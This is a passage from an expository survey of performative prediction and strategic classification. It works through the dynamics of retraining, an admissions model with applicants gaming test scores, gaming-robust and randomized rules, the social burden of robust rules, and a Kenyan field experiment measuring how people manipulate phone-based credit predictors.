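Without strong convexity, retraining can swing forever even if the data respond only slightly to the rule. Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let y = εθ. The only stable rule is θ = 0. But whenever y is positive, however small, the best fit is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is θ = 1, and the rule alternates between the two forever. Something similar can happen without smoothness, because at a kink in the loss a small change in the data can move the best fit a long way. In one example, the rule alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), so a weaker response makes the swings wider.

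In the third example, the loss (y − θ)² is well behaved, but the outcome may respond too strongly to the rule. The outcome is y = 1 + εθ, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. For ε = 0.5, θ converges to 2. For ε = 1, θ rises by 1 every round and no stable rule exists. For ε above 1, the stable rule is 1/(1 − ε), but retraining moves θ away from it unless θ starts exactly there.

If the response jumps, no finite ε can bound it. Suppose y is 1 when θ is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Retraining with the squared loss then alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable rule exists, although the optimal rule is θ = 1/2. Jumps matter in practice because institutions often act on a cutoff, and may treat someone who just misses it quite differently from someone who just passes.

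Where the theorem applies, Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable rule is also close to the optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a person's data shift by one unit. This bound compares two rules that are both in use, so it doesn't guarantee that either is as accurate as the original rule was before people began to respond.

They also simulated a bank that retrains a credit score while borrowers game it. The data came from 18,357 real loan records with ten features, and simulated borrowers could alter three of them, such as the number of open credit lines, without changing their chance of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter, and failed to converge when they were easy to alter. Only the smallest sensitivity they report, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition. A variant that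 adjusts the rule by one small step per round still converged at small values of ε, although none of the values met the corresponding condition, so the condition is not always necessary. For full retraining, though, no looser condition would guarantee convergence in general, because the example with y = 1 + εθ fails to converge as soon as ε reaches γ/β, which is 1 in that example.

Every borrower in the simulation shifts their features by the same amount, which corresponds to equal gaming ability in the university model. The simulation therefore tests whether retraining can keep up as borrowers change their features, but it leaves out the kind of gaming that destroys information, in which some borrowers game far more than others.

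### The university refits its formula every year

In the university model, an applicant with gaming ability *g* inflates their score by *wg*, where *w* is the weight currently in use. If everyone has the same gaming ability, the formula is stable after one refit. The refit corrects the intercept and leaves the slope unchanged, so applicants have no reason to change what they do.

If half the applicants have g = 3 and half have g = 7, the variance of the scores is 2 + 4w². Their covariance with ability is always 1, so the university's next weight is

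wₜ₊₁ = 1/(2 + 4wₜ²).

We assume that the university eventually observes every applicant's ability and that applicants respond immediately to the formula in use. The last column of the table gives each formula's mean squared error while it is in use. This includes any error in the intercept, which the university fitted to the previous year's inflation.

| Formula | Weight | Variance of scores under it | Error in use |
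|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 3.00 | 2.313 |
| First refit | 0.333 | 2.44 | 0.682 |
| Second refit | 0.409 | 2.67 | 0.653 |
| Third refit | 0.375 | 2.56 | 0.614 |
| Fourth refit | 0.390 | 2.61 | 0.618 |
| Stable formula | 0.385 | 2.59 | 0.615 |

The weight alternates between too high and too low. When it is low, applicants game the scores less, so the scores are cleaner and the next refit raises the weight, which leads to more gaming. Each refit cuts the distance from the stable weight by a little more than half. Most of the improvement comes in the first year, when the university corrects the average overprediction.

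The stable error of 0.615 is above the formula's error of 0.5 before the university used it. Fitting the slope to the inflated scores removes 0.083 of the 0.25 that unequal gaming had added to the error. Another 0.052 disappears because applicants inflate their scores less when each point is worth less. The remaining 0.115 stays however often the university retrains the formula.

It stays because the university still can't tell ability from gaming ability. Under the stable formula, an applicant with g = 7 scores 1.54 points more than an equally able and equally lucky applicant with g = 3. Once the scores are fixed, a new slope can't change the order of the applicants, since the formula has only one predictor. Retraining finds the right weight for the present population's scores, but it doesn't restore the information that gaming removed from them. To recover that information, the university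 would need to observe something else about the applicants or give them less reason to game.

The stable formula isn't optimal either. With the right intercept, a weight of 1/3 would have an error of 0.605, slightly below the stable formula's 0.615. But if a university tried this weight and then refitted, it would get a weight of 0.409 and abandon the better formula.

### When the formula never settles

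Now suppose that gaming ability has a variance of 100 instead of 4. The mean can still be 5, for instance if one applicant in five has g = 25 and the others cannot game at all. The next weight is then 1/(2 + 100wₜ²). Starting from 0.5, the university cuts the weight to 0.037. At that weight there is little gaming to distort the new data, so the next refit raises the weight to 0.468. The following refit cuts it again, to 0.042. The weights end up alternating between about 0.456 and 0.044, so the university nearly ignores the score every other year.

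Each year the university uses the formula that would have suited the year before. In the years when it trusts the scores, the error is 5.7, compared with 1 from predicting the average for everybody. In the other years the error is 0.92, although the scores are then clean enough that a well-fitted formula could achieve 0.54.

A stable weight exists at about 0.185, with an error of 0.815. If the university started there, every refit would return the same weight. But after any small departure, the next refit overshoots the stable weight and lands farther from it than before.

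Retraining begins to alternate between two weights when the variance of gaming ability, *v*, exceeds 32. If the current weight is w, the next is 1/(2 + vw²). Near the stable weight, each refit multiplies a small deviation by the derivative of this expression, −2vw/(2 + vw²)². At the stable weight, 1/(2 + vw²) equals w, so the derivative is −2vw³. The same equation gives vw³ = 1 − 2w, so the multiplier is −2(1 − 2w). Deviations shrink only if the multiplier is smaller than 1 in size, which requires w to be above 1/4. The stable weight is above 1/4 only when v is below 32. When v is above 32, the two alternating weights add up to 1/2 and their product is 2/v.

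Higher stakes have the same effect as more varied gaming ability. If the reward for each point of predicted ability were *k* times as large, inflation would be *k* times as large at any given weight, and the variance of gaming ability would count *k*² times as much. With the original abilities of 3 and 7, retraining would stop converging once the reward reached about 2.8 times its original size. So an institution could retrain successfully for years, then see its formula start to swing just because the places it allocates had become more valuable.

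The university could easily stop the swings by moving only halfway from the old weight to the refitted one each year. The weight would then converge to 0.185 even with a variance of 100, but the university would still be left with the error of 0.815.

### Retraining towards a stable signal

Much of the theory treats a strong response as an obstacle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, instead looks for something in the outcome that the predictions do not affect. If *h* is the predictor in use, Hardt assumes that people or items with features X have an average outcome of

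E[Y | X] = αf*(X) + βh(X).

Here β is the strength of the feedback from predictions to outcomes, no longer the smoothness of the loss. The function f* is the *stable signal*, and α is its strength. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The stable signal might be the video's quality, and the second term arises because the platform gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch. The coefficient β can also be negative, as when a high predicted risk leads a doctor to treat the patient successfully.

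With squared loss, the best new predictor is the conditional mean, so retraining replaces h with αf* + βh. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the predictions converge to f*, even though the platform's influence is nine times as strong. Convergence is slow because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. It takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the original error.

When β = 1, each round adds another αf* to the predictions, and there is no stable predictor. When β is above 1, the predictions grow faster each round. A stable predictor exists in that case, αf*/(1 − β), but its coefficient on f* is negative, so it would rank the worst videos first.

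Hardt's solution is *regularization*, a penalty on large predictions that statisticians usually add to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it weakens the feedback. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the update becomes

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

This converges whenever 1 + δ is larger than the size of β, so a large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. The limit is αf*/(1 + δ − β). If α = 1, β = 3 and δ = 6, for example, the predictions settle at a quarter of f*. The videos are then in the right order, but the actual watch times are 1.75 times f*, seven times what the platform predicts. Hardt is clear that only the ranking is preserved. That may be enough for choosing which video to show first, but not for setting a loan's interest rate or telling a patient their risk.

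When only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictor to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictor converges to the direction of f* for any positive β, unless the first predictor was exactly the reverse of f*.

This seems encouraging for an admissions office, which mostly needs a ranking, but it doesn't cover gaming. Hardt lets the distribution of features change almost arbitrarily in response to the predictor, so the platform may see more videos of one kind and fewer of another. But the average outcome for a video with given features may change only by the feedback term. When applicants game their scores, their abilities stay the same, so the average ability of those with a given score changes.

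In the university model, if gaming ability is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, the average ability of applicants with score x is (x − 5w)/(2 + 4w²). Hardt's theorem does not apply here because it requires this average to be an affine function of the rule in use, which would mean that equal changes in the weight always have equal effects. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.25 lowers the correct slope by 0.056, but raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it by another 0.111. The version of the theorem for rules with a fixed set of weights requires the same kind of relation, so it does not apply either.

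Regularization nevertheless stops the cycle in this model. Hardt's penalty has the same effect on convergence as dividing the variance of gaming ability by (1 + δ)². With a variance of 100, δ = 1 reduces the effective variance to 25, below the threshold of 32. The weight then settles, very slowly, at about 0.133, with an error of 0.80. This error is slightly lower than at the unpenalized stable weight, because a lower weight discourages gaming. But the score still contains gaming ability, and no penalty on the size of the predictions can separate it out.

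Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that increasing the regularization penalty until retraining converges can eliminate the meaningful stable rules. In the university model, a very large penalty would reduce the weight almost to zero, giving a rule that is stable but barely uses the test.

### Using a mixture of rules

A university that uses one weight can find its stable formula by solving a cubic equation if it knows the variance of gaming ability. Finding a stable rule with many weights is much harder. Anagnostides and colleagues show that once the ratio εβ/γ rises even slightly above 1, finding a single stable rule is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem with no known efficient method. This holds even with a quadratic loss and a population that responds linearly, so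 more sophisticated methods than retraining would face the same difficulty.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty by letting the institution choose at random among several rules. They call a mixture of rules stable if no single rule would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They show that many ordinary learning methods lead to a stable mixture however people respond, even if the response jumps at a cutoff.

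One result applies to retraining methods with *no regret*. An institution's regret is its total loss over all rounds, minus the loss that the best single rule would have had on the same data. A method has no regret if the average regret per round falls to zero. Mathematicians have long known methods that guarantee this against an opponent who sees each rule before choosing the data. A population that responds to the rule can do no more harm than such an opponent, so the guarantee also holds for the population. If the institution draws at random from all the rules it has used, the mixture's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed rule only by the average regret, apart from sampling error.

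Retraining on only the latest data doesn't have this property. In the university's cycle, the two alternating formulas have an average error of about 3.3, while predicting the average for everybody would have an error of 1, so the two formulas are not a stable mixture.

Fitting the rule to all past data works better than fitting it to the latest round alone. In the example where outcomes jump at θ = 1/2, retraining on the latest round alternates between 0 and 1 forever, but Farina and Perdomo show that retraining on the whole history brings the rule ever closer to the optimal value, 1/2. Using all past data also helps the university. With a variance of 100, pooling equal numbers of applicants from every year, including the year before the score was used, gives successive weights of 0.5, 0.062, 0.085 and 0.105. After the initial drop, the weights climb slowly towards the stable value of 0.185.

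Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for this kind of retraining requires the loss to be strongly convex for each person separately. Squared error is not, because many different lines fit a single applicant perfectly, so the guarantee does not cover the university's formula. For squared error, Farina and Perdomo obtain a stable mixture with another method, the online Newton step, which adjusts the rule a little after each observation.

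A mixture is also awkward to use on people who prepare in advance, because the theory assumes that people respond to the particular rule drawn. A university could satisfy this assumption by drawing one formula each year and announcing it before applicants decide how much coaching to buy. If it drew the formula only after they had taken the test, they would respond to the average weight, and the data would not fit the theorem's assumptions.

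The first method may need a great many deployments, and an admissions office can try only one formula a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) presents a method in which the number of deployments grows roughly with the number of weights times the logarithm of the precision required. Each tenfold gain in precision then adds about the same number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. Farina and Perdomo also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1 and the loss is well behaved, the institution can average the weights of the rules in the resulting mixture to get a single stable rule.

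None of these methods makes a stable rule accurate. Farina and Perdomo mention earlier work with constructed examples in which the stable rules have the highest error of any available rule.

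## Rules that anticipate the response

A university that retrains its formula every year fits each version to behaviour that an earlier version caused. It could instead find the optimal formula, rather than a stable one, by working out how applicants would respond to each formula it might use and keeping the one with the lowest error after they respond.

### The institution moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits before the other responds. The first player, Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant. The second player, Contestant, represents the applicants. Contestant sees the rule and can alter an applicant's features at a cost. Contestant gains from this whenever acceptance is worth more than the least costly alteration that secures it. Jury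 succeeds if its decision is right for the applicant's original features.

In their example, a school learns that pupils do better if their parents own many books, and parents respond by buying books they don't read. Suppose the school should admit children whose families already own at least 100 books, and that every family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with 60 or more books gets in. If it sets the bar at 140, a family with 100 books buys 40 more and gets in, while a family with 99 would need 41 and buys none. The school then makes the right decision about everyone, although many families have inflated their numbers.

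This works only because all families are willing to buy the same number of books. If some would buy 80 and others only 10, a family that started with 60 could reach the bar of 140 while a family that started with 100 could not. As in the university model, gaming is easy to correct only when everyone games to the same degree.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule from examples when costs are *separable*, meaning that the cost of moving from features x to features y is c₂(y) − c₁(x), or zero if that is negative. Books fit this description, but *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic in general, because they imply that of any two applicants, at least one could take on the other's features at zero cost. This is implausible when one has good grades but no work experience and the other has work experience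 but poor grades. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable.

They also tried their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, with an assumed cost for each change a spammer might make. It beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. A standard classifier does better when nobody games, so they also tested mixtures of the two, which were often both accurate and hard to game.

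### Giving the score less weight than the data justify

In the university model with gaming abilities of 3 and 7, a formula with weight w and the right intercept has three sources of error. It misses part of the variation in ability, which contributes (1 − w)². It also picks up luck, which contributes w², and unequal inflation, which contributes 4w⁴. The total is

1 − 2w + 2w² + 4w⁴.

The error is lowest when 8w³ + 2w = 1, which gives a weight of 0.341. It is then 0.605, compared with 0.615 for the stable formula and 0.5 before anyone gamed the test. Choosing the weight in advance therefore removes less than a tenth of the extra error that remains after retraining.

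The table separates lost information from misfit, as Frankel and Kartik do. Lost information remains even with the best straight line, and misfit comes from using a different line. The figures are rounded.

| Weight | Lost information | Misfit | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (original) | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.750 |
| 0.385 (stable) | 0.615 | 0 | 0.615 |
| 0.341 (optimal) | 0.594 | 0.010 | 0.605 |
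| 0.200 | 0.537 | 0.149 | 0.686 |
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

A lower weight always makes the scores more informative, because applicants have less reason to inflate them. But a university that gives informative scores too little weight wastes them. At the stable weight, misfit is zero and therefore at its minimum, so a small step away adds very little. Lowering the weight by 0.01 reduces the information loss by about 0.0046 and adds only about 0.0005 of misfit. Each further step recovers less information and adds more misfit, until the two changes balance at a weight of 0.341.

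Frankel and Kartik prove that, in their model, the best linear rule always gives the data some weight, but less than any stable rule with a positive weight. In their main example, where luck plays no part, the weight is 1 before anyone games the data, 0.68 under the stable rule and 0.59 under the best one.

The university would find it hard to keep the optimal weight of 0.341. If it announces that weight, the weight that best fits the scores it then receives is 0.406. Switching to 0.406 after applicants have taken the test would cut the error from 0.605 to 0.594, since nobody could inflate their score in response. But next year's applicants would expect 0.406 and prepare for it. The error would then be 0.626 even with a corrected intercept, which is worse than under the stable formula. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the weight it would be tempting to switch to is 0.74.

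Competition makes the temptation stronger. A bank that underweights credit data is at a disadvantage against banks that use the data fully, as is a college that underweights test scores when its competitors don't. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to end up at the stable rule, and suggest that admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete more. They see a case for government intervention, or even collusion. They also point to a model by Ian Ball in which an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, commits to a way of combining the data. The lender sees only the combined score and can use it as it likes.

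The benefit of commitment can be much larger than in the university's case. When people with high natural actions are much worse at gaming, Frankel and Kartik find cases in which the stable rule is barely better than ignoring the data while the optimal rule is almost perfect. The advice can also reverse. If the skill of preparing for a test also helps students at university, the university may want to predict that skill too. If that skill matters enough, the best weight is above the stable one, because stronger incentives make scores more informative about it. An institution that wants people to work hard for the test also has a reason to raise the weight.

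### When the cost of manipulation is known

The university in the model knows exactly how gaming ability varies among its applicants. Hennessy and Goodhart likewise assume that the statistician knows what it costs people to manipulate each *covariate*, or predictor, and they use this knowledge in a procedure for choosing weights. The statistician starts with clean data from before the rule existed. For each candidate set of weights, they alter the data as people would if those weights were in force, then measure the error on the altered data. They choose the weights with the lowest error.

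If the cost depends on the absolute size of the manipulation, lowering the intercept corrects the predictions, as in the university model with equal gaming. If it depends on the percentage change, people with larger true values add more, so the slope has to fall. Suppose the clean data give a slope of 0.75, and people respond to a slope of b by raising the feature by a fraction b of its true value. A posted slope of 0.5 then leads everyone to raise the feature by half, and because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, the predictions are the same as with clean data.

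The correction is complete here because people with the same true features all manipulate by the same amount, but they still bear the cost of doing so. Hennessy and Goodhart find that averaging several models reduces this waste. With equal quadratic costs, the waste, like the bias, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If two formulas each give a weight of 1 to a different feature and 0 to the rest, each has a sum of 1. Their average gives both features a weight of 1/2, which halves the sum and therefore the waste.

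A lender's best policy can even be to make every borrower manipulate. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, study borrowers who can either raise a feature by a fixed amount or leave it alone, at a cost that differs between them. When the feature predicts repayment weakly, the lender should give it less weight than the clean data suggest, so that few borrowers raise it. When it predicts repayment strongly, the lender should give it more weight, so that all of them do. Everyone's feature then rises by the same amount, and the lender can correct for this by lowering the intercept. This option disappears with quadratic costs, and in their calculations the stable and optimal rules are similar.

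These results depend heavily on the form of the costs. Clean historical data contain no information about those costs, so an institution has to estimate them separately, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tried to do in a field experiment in Kenya.

### Rewarding causes

A different response is to reward only features that cause the outcome. Applicants who raise such a feature also raise the outcome, so their effort is not wasted and the prediction stays accurate.

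The data often don't show whether a feature causes the outcome it predicts. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more, and either explanation can produce the same correlation in the company's records. The policy improves the applicants if the first explanation is right, but if only the second is right, it merely produces more contributions.

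Miller and colleagues measure the improvement a rule causes as the average outcome after people respond to it, minus the average without it. They show that designing rules for improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Suppose a procedure could always find a rule that leads to improvement if one exists. For any two variables with a direct causal link, a researcher could treat one as the outcome and let people change only the other. If the procedure found a rule that improved the outcome, the other variable would have to be the cause. If it found none, the link would have to run the other way. The researcher could repeat this for every pair to find the direction of every link, which is generally impossible from observational data alone. The company therefore needs other evidence, such as an experiment.

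The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect in some way. Miller and colleagues add that the proof does not show that the problem is hard, since causal inference is often possible. But intuition is a poor substitute for causal inference. For example, they cite evidence that rewarding punctuality did not make workers more productive, though it sounds plausible that it would.

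The advice to reward only causes is also too strict. A test score is an effect of ability, so the advice, taken literally, would rule out every test. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule rewards only an effect of the outcome, but people find it easier to raise that effect together with a cause of the outcome than to raise it alone, so the rule improves the outcome. Similarly, a test can improve applicants' ability if studying is the easiest way to get a better score.

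Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a rule can achieve this. In their model, a person divides limited effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the resulting features. In one example, a teacher sets a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark.

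Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of either shortcut adds 3 points to one of them. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5. Studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds. Now suppose each shortcut adds 5 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each gains 2.5 points on each mark, compared with 2 from an hour of studying. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can then make studying the better choice.

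Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some rule can induce the desired effort unless people can convert it into other effort that does better on the features. A weighted sum of the features is enough. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who don't fully know the rule or how the features affect one another, and who want a good chance of passing rather than the highest possible score.

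The result also shows the limit of rewarding causes, because an institution seldom observes the cause itself. Reading may well help children at school, but the school in Hardt and colleagues' example counts books, and parents can buy books that nobody reads. Writing software may make people better engineers, but an employer who counts contributions will also count trivial ones. Rewarding a causal feature is safe only if improving the cause itself is the easiest way to raise the measurement, and that can change when somebody finds an easier way to fake it.

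### Falling back on credentials

Generative AI has made it much easier to produce a polished application. Qian and Yu (2026) ask how an employer should respond in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*. In their model, the employer sees each applicant's credentials and work history, which applicants cannot alter, and also asks for reports, such as cover letters or take-home assignments. Applicants can inflate these reports beyond their real skills, and how much they must spend to do so depends on their gaming ability. The employer has a fixed number of jobs and announces in advance how it will fill them. Qian and Yu judge a hiring rule by the value of the people it selects, minus what applicants spend on inflating their reports.

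As applicants with similar credentials differ more in their ability to game, the best rule converges to hiring on credentials alone. Qian and Yu call this *strategic feature collapse*. Frankel and Kartik had already shown that the best weight on manipulable data goes to zero as gaming ability varies more, but only for linear rules. Qian and Yu prove their result for all possible rules, including those that hire some applicants only with some probability.

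A weaker applicant who is good at gaming can imitate a stronger one who is not. Suppose two applicants have the same credentials, getting the job is worth 1, and inflating a report by d costs (d/g)² for someone with gaming ability g. If the stronger applicant has one more unit of skill and the weaker one has five more units of gaming ability, no rule can make the stronger applicant more than (1/5)² = 4 percentage points likelier to get the job, because with any larger gap the weaker applicant would copy the stronger one's report. This limit approaches zero as differences in gaming ability grow and differences in skill stay the same.

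Improving everyone's ability to game the rule by the same amount does not cause the collapse. A new writing tool therefore does the most damage if some applicants use it much better than others.

Hiring on credentials overlooks skilled people who lack them. Qian and Yu propose a second track to find some of these people. The employer hires applicants with strong credentials without asking for a report, and some of the others can qualify by submitting a very strong one. If the employer knows the highest gaming ability in a group, it can set a requirement that isn't worth meeting for less skilled members, even those best at gaming. Skilled members with nearly the highest gaming ability can still meet it. When gaming ability varies widely and some further conditions hold, this simple scheme captures almost all the benefit that any rule could still get from reports.

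But that benefit is small. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hiring on credentials alone is worth 1.375, and the best rule adds roughly 0.01/s, where s is the spread of gaming ability. With a spread of 10, the second track adds less than a tenth of a percent. It also helps only skilled applicants who are among the best at gaming, and it admits fewer people as the spread grows. If gaming ability has no upper limit, the benefit is even smaller.

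The main assumption is that gaming ability is unrelated to skill once the employer has taken credentials into account. Qian and Yu defend this with the example of surgeons, whose ability to polish a résumé with AI need not reflect how well they operate. But they also cite evidence that AI assistance helps weaker writers and weaker applicants most. If the people who inflate most tend to be less skilled, the result may not hold in the same form.

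### Secrecy and chance

An institution might prefer to keep its rule secret, since applicants cannot easily game a formula they don't know. Lenders often give this reason for not disclosing how they calculate credit scores. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for accurate decisions, but do not consider it robust. Information leaks, and outsiders can learn about a rule by watching who gets accepted. Milli, Miller and colleagues, in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

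Kleinberg and Raghavan object that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In the university model, a partial leak also makes the score less accurate. When everyone has a gaming ability of 5 and knows the rule, the score's correlation with ability stays at 0.71. If only half the applicants know it and the others do nothing, half the scores rise by 2.5 points and the correlation falls to 0.53, so the university would do better to tell everyone. Secrecy also removes the incentive to improve, because applicants cannot prepare for a standard they don't know.

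Randomness can discourage gaming even if everyone knows the rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, extends Hardt and colleagues' game to rules that accept each applicant with some probability. Suppose a school has places for half its applicants, half the applicants are qualified, and an unqualified applicant can fake a qualification for 40% of the value of a place. If the school admits only people who appear qualified and draws lots when there are too many, faking raises an unqualified applicant's chance from zero to at least a half, so all of them will fake. The school will then judge only half its applicants correctly, as if it had drawn lots among everyone.

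The school could instead admit people who appear qualified with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.3. An unqualified applicant's expected gain from faking then equals the cost, and a slightly smaller difference between the two probabilities would make faking a loss. If nobody fakes, the school fills the same number of places, makes the right decision on 70% of applicants, and saves the unqualified ones the cost of faking.

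But the school also turns away three in ten applicants it knows are qualified and admits others it knows are not. It would struggle to explain this to the people it rejects. Once the honest applications have arrived, the school would do better to ignore the lottery and admit everyone who is qualified, so it faces the same temptation as the university that promised to underweight its test. In Qian and Yu's second track, randomness helps only for some kinds of cost. With quadratic costs, a single demanding requirement works as well as any menu of chances when gaming ability varies widely.

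### Who pays for a robust rule

In the example with the books, the school made perfect decisions by raising its bar from 100 books to 140. A family with 100 books used to get in without buying any, and now has to buy 40 it doesn't need. Milli and colleagues call the average cost to qualified people of being accepted the *social burden* of a rule. They assume that larger improvements in one's apparent chance of success cost more, and that lowering it costs nothing. Under these assumptions, an institution can become more robust to gaming only by raising its bar. They prove that every gain in accuracy from doing so also increases the social burden, and that the most accurate rule has the highest burden of all the rules an institution would sensibly consider.

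The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose that books cost a minority of families twice as much, so that a place is worth only 20 books to them. Under the bar of 100, every qualified family gets in without buying anything. Under the bar of 140, a minority family with 100 books would have to buy 40 more for the price of 80 ordinary books, so it gives up. Milli and colleagues show that, as the institution becomes more accurate, the gap in burden between two groups grows if one group faces higher costs, or if costs are equal but qualified members of one group look less qualified on paper. They illustrate both cases with American credit-score data.

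Their measure counts the cost that keeps a qualified person out, even though that person never pays it. Braverman and Garg count only what qualified people spend. By that measure, the minority family that gives up bears no cost, which seems to miss the worst of the harm.

Milli and colleagues recommend a bar between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one. After a disaster, for example, an aid organisation should not demand burdensome proof from people in need, but it must also avoid giving much of its aid to people who are gaming the system. Milli and colleagues also favour stable rules, since in their model a stable bar is never higher than the optimal one and may be lower.

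For the university's formula, by contrast, the optimal weight is lower than the stable weight, so anticipating the response reduces gaming. The average burden on applicants falls by more than a fifth, from 0.37 to 0.29, while the prediction error hardly changes. Whether applicants gain or lose when an institution anticipates their response therefore depends on whether it raises the cutoff or lowers the reward for each extra point.

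Even then, an institution that cares only about accuracy will usually cause more gaming than is good for society as a whole. Hennessy and Goodhart find that a statistician penalizes large weights less than would a planner who also counted the cost of manipulation. Laufer and colleagues raise the broader concern that the evaluator's aim may differ from society's. In that case, a rule that nobody can game only helps the evaluator pursue the wrong aim more reliably.

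Qian and Yu describe an extreme case of wasted effort. An employer hires on credentials alone but still requires the applicants it hires to submit an impressive report, which they all manage to do. When gaming has become much easier for everyone, the employer can set the requirement so high that the effort of meeting it cancels almost all the benefit these applicants get from the job. The employer would hire the same people without the requirement, but it has no reason of its own to drop it.

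## Controlled experiments on gaming

An experiment can measure how easily people change a predictor, because researchers can observe the same people with and without a reward for changing it. If they also choose at random who gets the reward in a given week, they can separate gaming from changes that would have happened anyway.

### A phone app in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report a controlled experiment on gaming with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They modelled it on digital credit apps, which make small loans based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time, and some borrowers had learned to game the lenders. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

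Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people according to a prediction of their income, intelligence or some other characteristic that the researchers had already measured. The app ran in the background and recorded data such as when people called and texted, which apps they used and when they charged the battery, giving over 1,000 measures of behaviour.

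Each week, the app offered each participant a challenge. In control weeks, everyone received the same payment however they used their phone. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and a few rates were negative. In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income.

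If the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change, as in the university model, a person with gaming ability g who earns b cents per unit changes the behaviour by m = gb/c units, where c measures how hard it is to change. The researchers set b and observed m in the single-behaviour weeks, so they could estimate c for each behaviour. It was about 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls. At a cent each, someone with a gaming ability of 1 would send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and the day-to-day variation in someone's texts was much harder to change than the number of texts.

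People's responses were roughly proportional to the payment, as this formula implies, although they seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as a person at the 10th. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more from person to person once the app paid for them. Gaming destroys information only when people game to different degrees, so the number of texts was a bad predictor both because it was easy to change and because the changes varied more between people.

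### Accuracy when participants knew the rule

For each characteristic, the researchers fitted two formulas. They fitted the standard one with LASSO, a common method that penalizes large weights and drops weak predictors. They chose the gaming-aware formula's weights much as Hennessy and Goodhart proposed, but with measured costs instead of assumed ones. They could not know a new user's gaming ability, so they averaged the error over many draws from the estimated distribution of that ability. Each formula used at most three behaviours, so that participants could follow it on a small screen.

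The standard formula for income added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and 0.07 cents for each incoming text, and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The gaming-aware formula still added 0.54 cents for each outgoing call, but deducted only 0.11 cents for each outgoing text. It also dropped incoming texts and instead made a deduction for evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change.

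The researchers randomly assigned the formulas and whether participants saw only the target, such as "high-income earner", or also the formula and a calculator showing what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error of the payments in dollars (the root mean squared error), pooled over all the characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Gaming-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
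| Model's prediction for participants who know the rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Observed, participants do not know the rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Observed, participants know the rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that an institution could limit the loss from disclosure to 9.3% by switching to the gaming-aware rule when it made its formula public. That figure compares the disclosed gaming-aware rule with the hidden standard rule. Compared with the gaming-aware rule kept hidden, the loss is about 11%. The gap between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but the gap for income alone was only $0.19 and could easily be due to chance.

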